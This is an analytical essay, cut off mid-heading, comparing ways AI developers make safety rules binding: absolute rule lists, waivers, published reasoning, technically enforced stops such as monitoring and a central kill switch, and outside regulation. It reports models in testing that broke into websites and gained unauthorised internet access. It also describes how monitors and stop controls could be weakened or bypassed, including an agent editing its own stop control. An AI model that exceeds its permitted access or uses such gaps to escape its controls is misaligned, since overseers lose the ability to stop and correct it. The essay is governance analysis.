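| A second engineer has tried to reach the internet from the test machines, and failed, before a hacking test starts | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| Two named people have approved any copy of the weights outside approved storage | Yes | Yes | Keep |
| The classifiers for weapons questions are running before a public service opens | Yes | Yes | Keep |
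| Reviewers have examined each training environment thoroughly | Yes | No | Reject |
| Safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently | Yes | No | Reject |
| Regular tests finish by their due date | Rarely, if the delay is a few days | Yes | Reject |
| The team publishes the model's documentation on the day of release | No | Yes | Reject |

The last two rejections are easy to accept. A missed deadline is worth recording and explaining, but few engineers would think it right to stop all work over one.

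Reviewing training environments is a harder case, because a careless review could let a model learn to deceive its testers. The developer could rewrite the rule so that a second reviewer must sign each review. Anyone could check for the signature, but it wouldn't show that the review was careful, since a reviewer can sign after five minutes. A short list will tend to leave out careful, open-ended work like this, even when it matters more than some of the steps on the list.

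The four surviving rules must also meet ISMP's condition that staff can follow them every time. Some hacking tests may need an internet connection, for instance to download software. The developer could limit the second rule to tests that are supposed to run offline, or let staff connect only through a server that holds approved downloads. If it instead adds "except when the test requires access", teams will soon claim the exception for tests that don't need it.

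The first rule has the same problem as bar codes. If a full set of tests takes two weeks and a new version arrives every week, staff can't comply. The developer would have to speed up the tests or release fewer versions before making the rule absolute.

### When following the rule is wrong

The main objection to absolute rules is that one of them will eventually require the wrong action. Marx, who had worked on safety in aviation, nuclear power and medicine, said that "some policy violations are going to be the right thing to do". Anthropic gave up its lists of controls for future models for a similar reason.

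Suppose users find a way to get serious help with weapons from a public model. Engineers have a retrained version that fixes the problem, but nobody has run the full tests on it. A strict reading of the first rule in the table would leave the dangerous version running for two weeks.

The developer could withdraw the old version while it tests the new one. This often works well, and it makes absolute rules less dangerous for software than for surgery, where stopping can leave a patient open on the table. It works less well if customers depend on the model for something urgent, such as defending a hospital's computers against an attack. Like a surgical team, the developer should adopt such a rule only after judging that stopping is nearly always safer than continuing.

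Some cases will remain, and supporters of the short list usually propose that someone outside the project be able to grant narrow waivers for them. The best-known model comes from the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts. It recommended an independent engineering authority that alone could grant waivers from the shuttle's technical standards. NASA's headquarters would fund the authority directly, and the authority would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, so that the programme couldn't avoid asking for a waiver by calling a problem normal. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," a board member said, according to Warwick's report for the aviation news site FlightGlobal.

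One of the nine rules on IOGP's list is a weaker version of this idea. It requires workers to get authorisation before they disable safety equipment or depart from a procedure. The authorisation doesn't have to come from someone independent of the job, so a supervisor who is behind schedule might be able to give it.

AI developers would find the board's standard hard to meet, because the executives who make the final decisions about safety are also responsible for revenue and launch dates. A committee of the board of directors with its own staff and budget would come closer to meeting it. The committee would also have to be available at short notice, since waivers are easiest to justify in an emergency.

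The waiver is a concession, because it means the rules do have exceptions, although nobody can grant one to themselves or their own team. Staff keep most of the benefit, because they still don't have to make the decision under pressure. Outsiders lose more, unless the company publishes its waivers, because they can no longer tell from the rule alone what the company will do.

### The rules left off the list

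Another worry is that staff will treat everything outside the list as optional. If a company calls nine rules life-saving, a busy worker may conclude that its other procedures don't save lives. People who write such lists clearly expect this. *3 Golden Rules for every Golden Rules programme*, from the British safety magazine SHP, says that the other health and safety laws still matter, and IOGP insists that its nine rules don't replace a company's other procedures. ISMP warns that when a hospital has too many red rules, staff may stop thinking critically about dangers that the rules don't mention.

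These are warnings from experienced people, not measurements. Some indirect evidence comes from British general practice, where the government began paying doctors in 2004 for meeting targets on a long list of tasks. In *Effect of UK Quality and Outcomes Framework pay-for-performance programme*, Ho, Mercer and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of the scheme, including one that tracked 19 measures of care the scheme never rewarded. The typical unrewarded measure matched the level predicted from earlier trends after one year, but was 1.9 percentage points below the predicted level after three years.

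The decline was larger, at 4.3 points, for nine simple tasks that a doctor can do in any appointment, and only 0.2 points for ten measures of treatment. This pattern is consistent with doctors neglecting small jobs that no longer seemed to count, but the earlier improvement might also have slowed without the scheme. The doctors were responding to money and to a list of more than 150 items, so an AI developer's engineers might respond quite differently to a list of four safety rules with no bonus attached.

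As a precaution, IOGP requires companies to have a working safety system, with risk assessments, trained staff, work permits and emergency plans, before they adopt the list. An AI developer that adopted four absolute rules without comparable procedures would have little protection against dangers the rules didn't cover.

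## The case for judgement with published reasons

When a policy has only a short list of absolute rules, staff have to interpret ordinary procedures to make most safety decisions. Supporters of judgement with published reasons think staff should interpret nearly all safety rules too.

### Rules as limits and rules as skilled work

Safety researchers were debating mandatory rules and discretion long before AI developers wrote policies. In *Working to rule or working safely?*, Hale and Borys (2013) drew on research published since 1986 to contrast two views of workplace rules. Many managers see rules as limits that experts set in advance and workers must obey, and they see any departure as bad behaviour that the organisation should suppress. Other people see rules as patterns of skilled work, which experienced workers develop on the job and keep adjusting because no text can cover every situation.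 On this view, adjusting rules well is a large part of a worker's competence.

Suppose an AI developer's procedure tells testers to ask every new model the same 500 questions about biology. A tester discovers that the questions were in the newest model's training data, so its score will mean little. A manager who sees rules as limits would want her to run the test anyway and ask whoever wrote the procedure to change it, while one who sees following rules as skilled work would expect her to write new questions, since she understands what the test is for. Her test is probably better, but a new colleague who watches her may conclude that the official questions are optional.

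*Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism* (Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues, 2022) lists weaknesses of each view in a summary of Hale and Borys's review. Written rules from above help novices and let a regulator check for breaches, but organisations tend to leave them unchanged until the work changes significantly or an accident happens, and to deal with each exception by adding another rule. Rules that experts adapt on the spot fit the work better, but outsiders can't see them and can't easily tell a skilled departure from a careless one.

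Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes a bind for workers, who can fail to adapt a procedure when they need to or adapt it badly. Stricter enforcement makes bad adaptations rarer, but it also makes people more likely to follow a procedure that doesn't fit.

### Exceptions that nobody else can see

Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues studied a flight squadron in the Royal Netherlands Air Force. They interviewed 12 of its 55 members about what made their work difficult and how they coped, and collected 33 situations in which the squadron's goals conflicted. In 22 of these, staff had developed an unofficial routine. Some routines were within the rules. For instance, an official request for training land took at least two weeks, so staff fitted all the necessary information onto one page. But 12 of the 22 routines broke a rule or guideline, and people outside the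 squadron could not see seven of those 12.

The researchers judged that 19 of the 22 routines improved productivity, while four improved safety and four made the work slightly riskier. Three of the four riskier routines broke rules. The researchers also found that staff had tested only one routine for new risks and shared only one with other units.

These ratings are based on the squadron members' own accounts, and the researchers chose the squadron because it seemed good at improvising. Even so, the results are a reason to be wary of judgement that nobody outside the team can see, because these experienced professionals apparently adopted most of their routines without checking for new dangers.

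Hale and Borys want organisations to acknowledge such adaptations openly. Staff who have to follow the rules would help write them and discuss them regularly with their immediate supervisors, who would consult technical, safety and legal experts. The organisation would monitor how the rules worked and revise them. They offered this as a framework for others to test, so their paper isn't evidence that it prevents accidents.

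Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues recommend letting workers knowingly depart from a rule, provided they explain the departure to peers and supervisors. After the task, they would hold a debriefing to compare the choice with the unit's goals and the risks involved. If the worker's solution was good, the organisation could test it and change the rule.

This differs from a waiver because the worker needs no permission beforehand. It suits mistakes that people can undo. If the tester's new biology questions turn out too easy, she can write harder ones and test the model again. A debriefing is much less useful after someone has stolen a model's weights, since the company can't get them back.

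### Why Anthropic gave up its pause rule

Anthropic applied similar reasoning to the whole company when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the rewrite, gives the fullest defence of the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He gives his own views rather than the company's, though he works there and had argued for the change for about a year.

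Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down if a model crossed certain thresholds before the required safeguards were ready. Staff knew how much this could damage the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable decision as a result, but he felt the pressure himself.

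Ambiguous test results made such pressure more dangerous. Anthropic had expected its thresholds to be much clearer. Once its models could pass most of the quick biology tests, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too simple to show that it was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also produced ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

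Karnofsky calls this gap a "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. A company that paused as soon as it could no longer show its models were safe would therefore have little evidence to persuade anyone else to stop. He thinks it would look "deluded and over-alarmist" in today's political climate, and that its rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

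The next thresholds would have required Anthropic to protect its model weights against state-backed attackers, and its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the safeguards ready in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

Anthropic supports this point with a RAND report that describes SL5, the report's top security level, as "currently not possible". But Anthropic recommends security close to SL4, one level lower, for the industry. The safeguards were also unachievable only for a company that meant to keep up its pace. Any developer can obey a pause rule by not training the model, which is the purpose of the rule.

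The case for dropping the rule therefore depends on whether a pause by one company would do more harm than good. Karnofsky believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He adds that a company in the lead can argue more credibly for everyone to slow down. He may be right, but he doesn't name the companies, and outsiders can't easily check. Every developer can also make the same argument, because each can believe it is more careful than its rivals.

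### What the old rule achieved

Karnofsky wants as much risk reduction as possible for each unit of "business pain". He thinks rigid commitments can use up safety staff's time, provoke a backlash and encourage people to follow the letter of a rule but ignore its purpose. His account of Anthropic's experience contains evidence for and against this view.

The old policy required Anthropic to make its models resist jailbreaks that could help someone build chemical or biological weapons. To do this, staff had to add classifiers to the systems that served customers, keep them fast and cheap, handle complaints about wrongly blocked requests, and get partner companies to run the same protections. Many of the people involved had other priorities. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved the same protection without something very like the policy.

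The results for computer security were more mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and worked hard to limit how quickly data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal large files such as model weights. Karnofsky worries that the company neglected less glamorous improvements as a result. Staff also disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop sophisticated employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others thought it required less.

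Karnofsky attributes most of the policy's success to everyone knowing that the company's leaders had publicly backed a goal. In May 2025, Anthropic published a report explaining why it believed its new safeguards met the required standard. When staff later discussed weakening a classifier or exempting a customer, someone often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Karnofsky liked that this discouraged riskier changes without forbidding them.

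This is some of the best evidence that publishing reasons can influence staff. However, the safeguards in the report were still mandatory, and a failure to maintain them could in principle have stopped a release. It's impossible to tell how much of the effect came from the prospect of explaining a change and how much from the rule.

### Qualified support and broken promises

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view of the new policy but came to support it cautiously. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could have kept the pause rule, obeyed it and fallen behind. It could have kept the rule and used an existing exception for cases in which competitors lacked equivalent safeguards, but that would have rewarded it for arguing that its own models added little risk. Or it could have dropped the rule openly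 and published more about its decisions, as it did.

Williams and Freund preferred the third option because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They still expect the change to make the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They think that admitting such risks in a report and then justifying the release won't cause the same alarm as a pause. They also worry that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without publishing more in return. They suggest additional, relatively undemanding promises, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

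Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanks Anthropic for admitting that it would not keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them and that breaking them will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another.

Many AI safety researchers write on LessWrong, and the discussion there of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gives some idea of what people had relied on. One commenter recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what and who had acted on it.

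Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and one critic in the discussion argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky disputes this in his essay. He first pushed for the new version in February 2025, and getting it adopted took a year of hard work. The old rule was therefore difficult to change, though a determined senior employee could still change it.

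Mowshowitz does not think Anthropic should have paused merely because it once said it would. He quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its promises. Both object to how the company made the original promise. If it intended to stop only when its competitors did too, it should have stated that condition much more prominently.

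In a second post with the same main title, Mowshowitz criticises the new policy for setting no condition that a model must meet before release. He argues that a company that only has to convince itself can always do so if the release matters enough. Karnofsky accepts part of this. He writes that the policy doesn't force Anthropic to produce good reports, and that it relies on the company employing people who take safety seriously. He hopes outsiders will compare companies' reports and put pressure on those that publish poor ones.

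### Who should declare a threshold crossed

Anthropic's staff felt pressure because the company both decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and bore the burden if it had. Anthropic responded by removing most of that burden. It could instead have given the decision to someone who wouldn't bear it, as the Columbia investigators recommended for NASA.

Karnofsky's reasons for caution about outside reviewers would apply to this arrangement too. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information, and Anthropic could do little about an unfair verdict because it couldn't discuss secret details in public. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and might become major donors to them. Despite these difficulties, METR carried out a review of this kind later in 2026 and questioned Anthropic's own estimate.

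An independent decision would not solve the problem of rivals, however. If a reviewer declared a threshold crossed and the old rule required a long pause, Anthropic's leaders could still believe that pausing would make the world less safe, and they could rewrite the policy. The pressure on staff is a good argument for an independent decision, or for a consequence the company can bear, such as board approval or a fixed delay. To justify dropping the pause altogether, Anthropic also needs its argument about less careful competitors.

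Karnofsky predicted that honesty would be easier once findings had less severe consequences. Anthropic's declaration in November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated AI research fits his prediction. But METR had already published its doubts, and Anthropic made the declaration in a securities filing nine days before its shares began trading, when it had strong legal reasons to disclose important facts.

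### The delayed training run

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had chosen to delay its next pre-training run, citing no rule that required it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay would last at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" given that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also listed pausing model launches among the company's voluntary safety measures.

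Anthropic planned to do a lot with the time. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring, safeguards and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was improving its training environments and pre-training data.

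Amodei said Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number somewhat supports Karnofsky's worry that the old policy had drawn attention away from routine security. But AI tools now find flaws that people used to miss, and Amodei thought other companies were finding them on a similar scale.

The delay shows that a developer can postpone valuable work without a rule requiring it. Mowshowitz had feared that Anthropic would stop considering a pause, or lose the practical ability to carry one out, once it no longer had a commitment. That didn't happen, at least for a delay of a few weeks.

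Investors don't seem to have minded much either. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI, reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Karnofsky had expected a company that paused alone to help its rivals raise money. One day's trading is weak evidence against him, since share prices move for many reasons and he had in mind a longer, more alarming pause.

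It's harder to say whether Anthropic used its discretion well. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January. Outsiders will see when training starts, but that statement gives them no standard for judging whether the weights are safe enough for it to start. In his essay, Amodei makes an even more open-ended promise that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would convince him.

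Anthropic also made its decision under unusual scrutiny. Since July, it and three other large developers had reported that models being tested took actions the companies had not planned or had prohibited, and some of these models had broken into websites. Even if no incident prompted the delay, the company might have been less cautious in a year with fewer incidents. A fair test of its judgement would include any delays that staff proposed and executives refused, which a company has little reason to publicise.

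Amodei also confirmed the experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research on more powerful ones. It applies to each model that "advances the frontier", and he sees it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

The fixed length is useful because an impatient research team can't negotiate a shorter wait. Anthropic still has to decide which models advance the frontier, though, and the team could argue that its model is only a minor update. Hale and Borys would probably approve of trying a rule before making it permanent, as long as the company learns from the trial. To learn from it, Anthropic should record how often teams ask to start early, what they are told, and whether the safety staff find anything during the two weeks that makes them want a longer wait.

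## The case for rules enforced by technical systems

Anthropic's 14-day wait works only if its research teams choose to observe it, and the same is true of any short list of absolute rules. Some people would rather not depend on that choice, and think a rule is mandatory only if work cannot continue unless teams follow it. They think a developer should therefore build its few critical rules into the computers that train and run models, and can leave the rest as text.

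A team could break a written 14-day rule by starting to use a new model on day ten, and colleagues might not notice. If the rule were built into the company's servers, they would reject the team's requests until day 15, so nobody would have to remember the rule and no junior engineer would have to confront an impatient senior one.

### Rules for staff and rules for agents

The argument has become stronger because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running code and using other tools, now do much of the work inside these companies. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* reports that by May 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and they measure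 the amount of code rather than its importance, but they suggest that people have much less time to check each change.

A safety policy binds an employee because she has read it, accepted it as part of her job and could lose the job for ignoring it. None of that applies to an AI agent. The developer can put the rule in the agent's instructions and train the agent to obey, but can't be sure that it will. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" during research and that it relies heavily on isolation and other security measures instead.

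*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also calls for technical controls to address risks that now appear during development itself. The institute is not trying to make those controls compulsory.

### What OpenAI required from August

OpenAI tightened its research rules after the Hugging Face incident in July, when its agents broke into another company's systems. On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It then paused internal activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported.

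OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new rules. Any research job that runs code written by a model, or other code that OpenAI doesn't trust, needs a stronger sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. Jobs involving Astra or hacking need the strictest protection. On 18 August, a significant number of jobs were still on hold, waiting for engineers to move them to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which implies that the safety rules had delayed some safety work.

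OpenAI also requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, one of its existing models, uses tools in an evaluation or in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for completing tasks). For Astra, the requirement covers all tool use. Small detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions.

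OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after this system detects concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are "expected to pause the activity".

This rule deals sensibly with doubt because an ambiguous alert pauses one activity, perhaps for an afternoon, which is much easier to accept than the long pauses that Anthropic's old policy could have required. But people still have to carry out the pause, and "expected" is weaker than "required". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, describes the procedure as calling for an immediate pause, which is firmer than OpenAI's own wording.

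OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to produce output. If a training run needs 1,000 chips to produce output, the monitors need about 200 more. The proportion varies a lot between jobs, and it doesn't apply to the company's whole computing budget. Still, monitoring is a large and recurring demand on computing power, and a research manager who is short of chips would have a reason to leave a few runs unmonitored if she were allowed to choose.

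OpenAI has some evidence that the monitoring works. According to Business Today, OpenAI replayed records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point in the records where the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company expanded its monitoring after the incident, so the test was easier than an unfamiliar attack would be.

### The central stop control

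A case in September showed that stopping a training run could still depend on people. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes when a model in training gained unauthorised internet access, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped", according to the company, as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours later. If this was a highest-priority alert, the August procedure called for a pause roughly two hours earlier.

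OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. On 9 November the company announced a central system for stopping research jobs, described in its post *Control Room*. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* notes that the post does not explicitly present the system as a response to the September case.

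*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, which gives each research job an identification number when it starts. The job must send that number with every request for model output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, checks with Control Room that the job still has permission and rejects its requests if someone has stopped it. A stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engines briefly store recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

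OpenAI chose to put this check in the inference engines because there are few of them and they work in much the same way, while research teams write their own code for experiments and change it constantly. The stop control therefore still works if a researcher forgets to include a safety check or writes one that fails. Her program may keep running after the stop, but it can't get any more output from a model.

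The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an order to stop. Under the August targets, an alert could take 30 minutes to arrive and the teams could spend another 30 minutes examining it, so a dangerous job could run for an hour even if everyone followed the procedure. According to Diario TI, the monitoring system can now send that order itself if a problem is serious enough, which would remove most of the delay. OpenAI would then need a reliable estimate of how often the monitor is wrong. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* reports that OpenAI has not disclosed any independent test of Control Room, how many jobs it has stopped or how many of those stops were false alarms.

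### How firm each rule is

OpenAI's post of 18 November, which includes the stop control, divides a model's development into research in sandboxes, use by employees and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before moving to the next stage. OpenAI's conclusions at each stage "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, and a committee of the board may oversee them.

One of the requirements became firmer during the autumn. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* stated only that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continued any frontier reinforcement learning run, and it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By 9 November, every research job in which a model acted as an agent needed an approved safety case. OpenAI had warned in September that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous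 as those in aviation or nuclear power, so an approved case may still fall well short of that standard.

The table below sorts the main rules by the strength of their wording, with the strongest at the top.

| How OpenAI words or enforces the rule | What is supposed to happen | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software blocks the work | A stopped research job gets no more output from any model | Nobody orders the stop |
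| "Require" | Jobs that run untrusted code have stronger isolation | OpenAI judges the isolation strong enough when it isn't |
| "Require" | OpenAI monitors models at Sol's level or above when they use tools in training or evaluation | The monitor misses the problem |
| "Require" | OpenAI completes a safety review before a model moves to the next stage | The reviewers are hurried or too lenient |
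| "Expected" | Three teams pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert in 30 minutes | The teams keep investigating while the activity continues |
| "Aim" | An alert goes out within 30 minutes | The alert is late |
| "Should" (September) | A developer has safety documentation before it continues a frontier training run | Training continues without it |
| "May" | The Safety Advisory Group reviews OpenAI's conclusions | The group never sees them |

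The "expected" pause is the best candidate for a hard stop. OpenAI could set Control Room to stop a job automatically 30 minutes after a serious alert unless someone had cleared the alert. The job would then stop even if a tired or confused team did nothing, whereas under the August wording it would continue.

The rule about safety cases could also be either a technical block or an instruction to staff. If Control Room blocks the registration of any job without an approved case, researchers can't skip the step, though they could still submit a thin case.

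### What happened when hospitals blocked prescriptions

Hospitals have much longer experience with this kind of control. Doctors usually order medicines on a computer, which warns them if two drugs are dangerous together. Hospitals call the warning a soft stop if the doctor can dismiss it and a hard stop if the doctor can't.

Doctors dismiss most soft stops. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 such warnings at a Saudi hospital during 2020, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. Many of these overrides may have been reasonable, since the most common explanation, given for 33% of them, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as the warning recommended. But doctors who get used to dismissing warnings may start to dismiss important ones too. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015)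 also raise this concern in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*.

One remedy is to rank warnings by severity. Paterno and colleagues (2009) compared two hospitals whose ordering systems checked for dangerous drug combinations. Doctors accepted 100% of the most severe warnings at the hospital that sorted warnings into tiers, against 34% at the hospital that did not, according to a summary in *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

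The difference is very large, but it's hard to know how much the tiers contributed to it. Paterno and colleagues analysed records from 2004 and did not assign hospitals to one system or the other at random, so the hospitals may have differed in their patients, staff or habits. The figure of exactly 100% is also suspicious, because people who have a choice rarely all make the same one. The system may have prevented doctors from overriding its most severe warnings. In that case, the study shows that hard stops work, but is weaker evidence about whether a clear ranking makes people pay attention.

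A randomised trial by Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania (2010) provides better evidence. It concerned the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so it was a strong candidate for a firm rule.

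The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to two groups. For one group, the computer blocked any order that would combine the drugs unless the clinician certified that the patient needed both. The researchers deliberately made certifying inconvenient and called the result a "nearly hard stop". For the other group, a pharmacist intervened, as was usual at the hospitals. In both groups, success meant that the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes.

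In the blocked group, 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) got the response the researchers wanted, compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. At the 13.5% rate, clinicians in the blocked group would have dropped about 26 orders, so the block seems to have prevented or postponed roughly 85 more.

The university's ethics board ended the trial early, after about six months, because four patients in the blocked group had waited too long for treatment they needed immediately. Two of the delays involved the antibiotic and two involved warfarin. None of the four was harmed. The board had first rejected the study because it thought the block was so obviously better that it would be unethical to give some patients only the usual arrangement.

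The trial measured what clinicians ordered, not how many cases of bleeding the block prevented, so we can't judge whether its benefits outweighed the four delays. The trial does show that even a well-chosen hard stop can cause harm its designers don't foresee. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But it also describes a case in which surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

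### Few stops and a quick exception

These studies suggest that a developer should have few hard stops and give people a fast way to get a legitimate exception, though both are difficult to arrange.

Monitoring on the scale OpenAI describes could easily produce too many alerts. If a developer ran 10,000 monitored jobs a week and its system wrongly flagged one in a hundred, staff would face 100 false alarms a week. After a month, they would probably treat a real alarm much as the Saudi doctors treated most of their warnings. If the system stopped every flagged job automatically, researchers would soon ask for a way around it.

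OpenAI's system reduces this problem by sending suspicious activity through several checks and reserving the highest-priority alert for likely breaches of critical boundaries. There is no established number of levels for such a system, even in medicine, where *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* reports no consensus on the number of tiers for drug warnings. One expert on its panel suggested accepting less risk when an easy alternative to the drug exists. By the same test, a developer could reasonably block a job that its staff could move to a safer server within an hour, but it should think harder before blocking one they have no other way to run.

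Even very good rules have some legitimate exceptions. After the trial, about 300 patients a year at two Pennsylvania hospitals still received both drugs, sometimes for good reasons, as with some patients who had HIV. The hospitals had gone back to having a pharmacist call the doctor to discuss the order. These calls change fewer prescriptions than the block did, but they let the doctor explain an urgent case to someone who understands it.

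An AI developer could combine the two approaches. The system would block the job, and an on-call safety engineer from outside the research team would have to answer any request for an exception within, say, 15 minutes. The system would automatically record each exception, which would cover one job and expire after a day. A slow, awkward form would also discourage frivolous requests, but it would delay urgent ones just as much.

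Delays usually matter less in AI research than in a hospital, because a training run that stops overnight loses time and money but doesn't leave a patient without medicine. Control Room also covers only research. OpenAI has separate ways to shut down the models it offers to the public, so a fault in Control Room shouldn't interrupt a customer's urgent work. Safety research is the main exception, because a developer might need a model to investigate a security breach while its controls are blocking all the models.

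### Who can switch a control off

How firmly a hard stop holds depends on the rules for changing it. OpenAI has dealt with the most obvious weakness. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the inference engines reject all requests until it is working again, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report. Engineers therefore can't bypass the system by turning it off. In November this arrangement covered all research on frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to the rest. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the company also searches continuously for models that staff are running outside the system.

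People could still weaken the control without switching it off. They could record a real alert as a false alarm, approve a poorly supported safety case, make the monitor less sensitive or change the inference engine so that it no longer checks for permission. Each of these has the effect of a waiver, even if nobody calls it one. They are also harder for outsiders to detect than a change in a published policy, because outsiders can compare successive versions of the policy, as Zhu did, but can't see the settings of a company's monitoring software.

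A developer should therefore require a waiver for any change to a critical control, and keep the record where the team that wants the change can't edit it. Senior researchers shouldn't get a permanent exemption because of their experience. *Development of a context model to prioritize drug safety alerts* reports that van der Sijs and colleagues warned against turning off drug alerts for experts, who also get distracted and forget things.

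The same restrictions have to apply to AI agents. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, which could include maintaining the controls on other models. An agent that can edit the code for its own stop control is no more restrained than an employee who can approve his own waiver. People would need to retain final approval over changes to that code, and have enough time and skill to understand what they were approving.

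No technical control can bind the people in charge of the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, executives can already reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and they could also tell engineers to loosen or remove Control Room. They would at least need the engineers' help, so more people would know about the decision and could object. But those people would all work for the company, and the public might never find out.

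## The case for enforcement from outside

OpenAI's executives could order engineers to remove a stop control, and Anthropic's leaders replaced their own pause rule once they no longer thought it wise. Supporters of outside enforcement conclude that a company can't keep any rule mandatory if it writes the rule, interprets it and decides when to waive it.

A safety officer can refuse a product team's request for a waiver. But when the chief executive, the investors and most of the staff all want a release, probably nobody inside the company can say no, though a regulator, an auditor or a judge might be able to.

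A law can also bind competitors. Anthropic dropped its pause rule largely because it expected less careful companies to carry on while it paused, and that reason would be much weaker if every developer had to pause. Amodei wrote in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", a line that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

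### What California's law does to a company's wording

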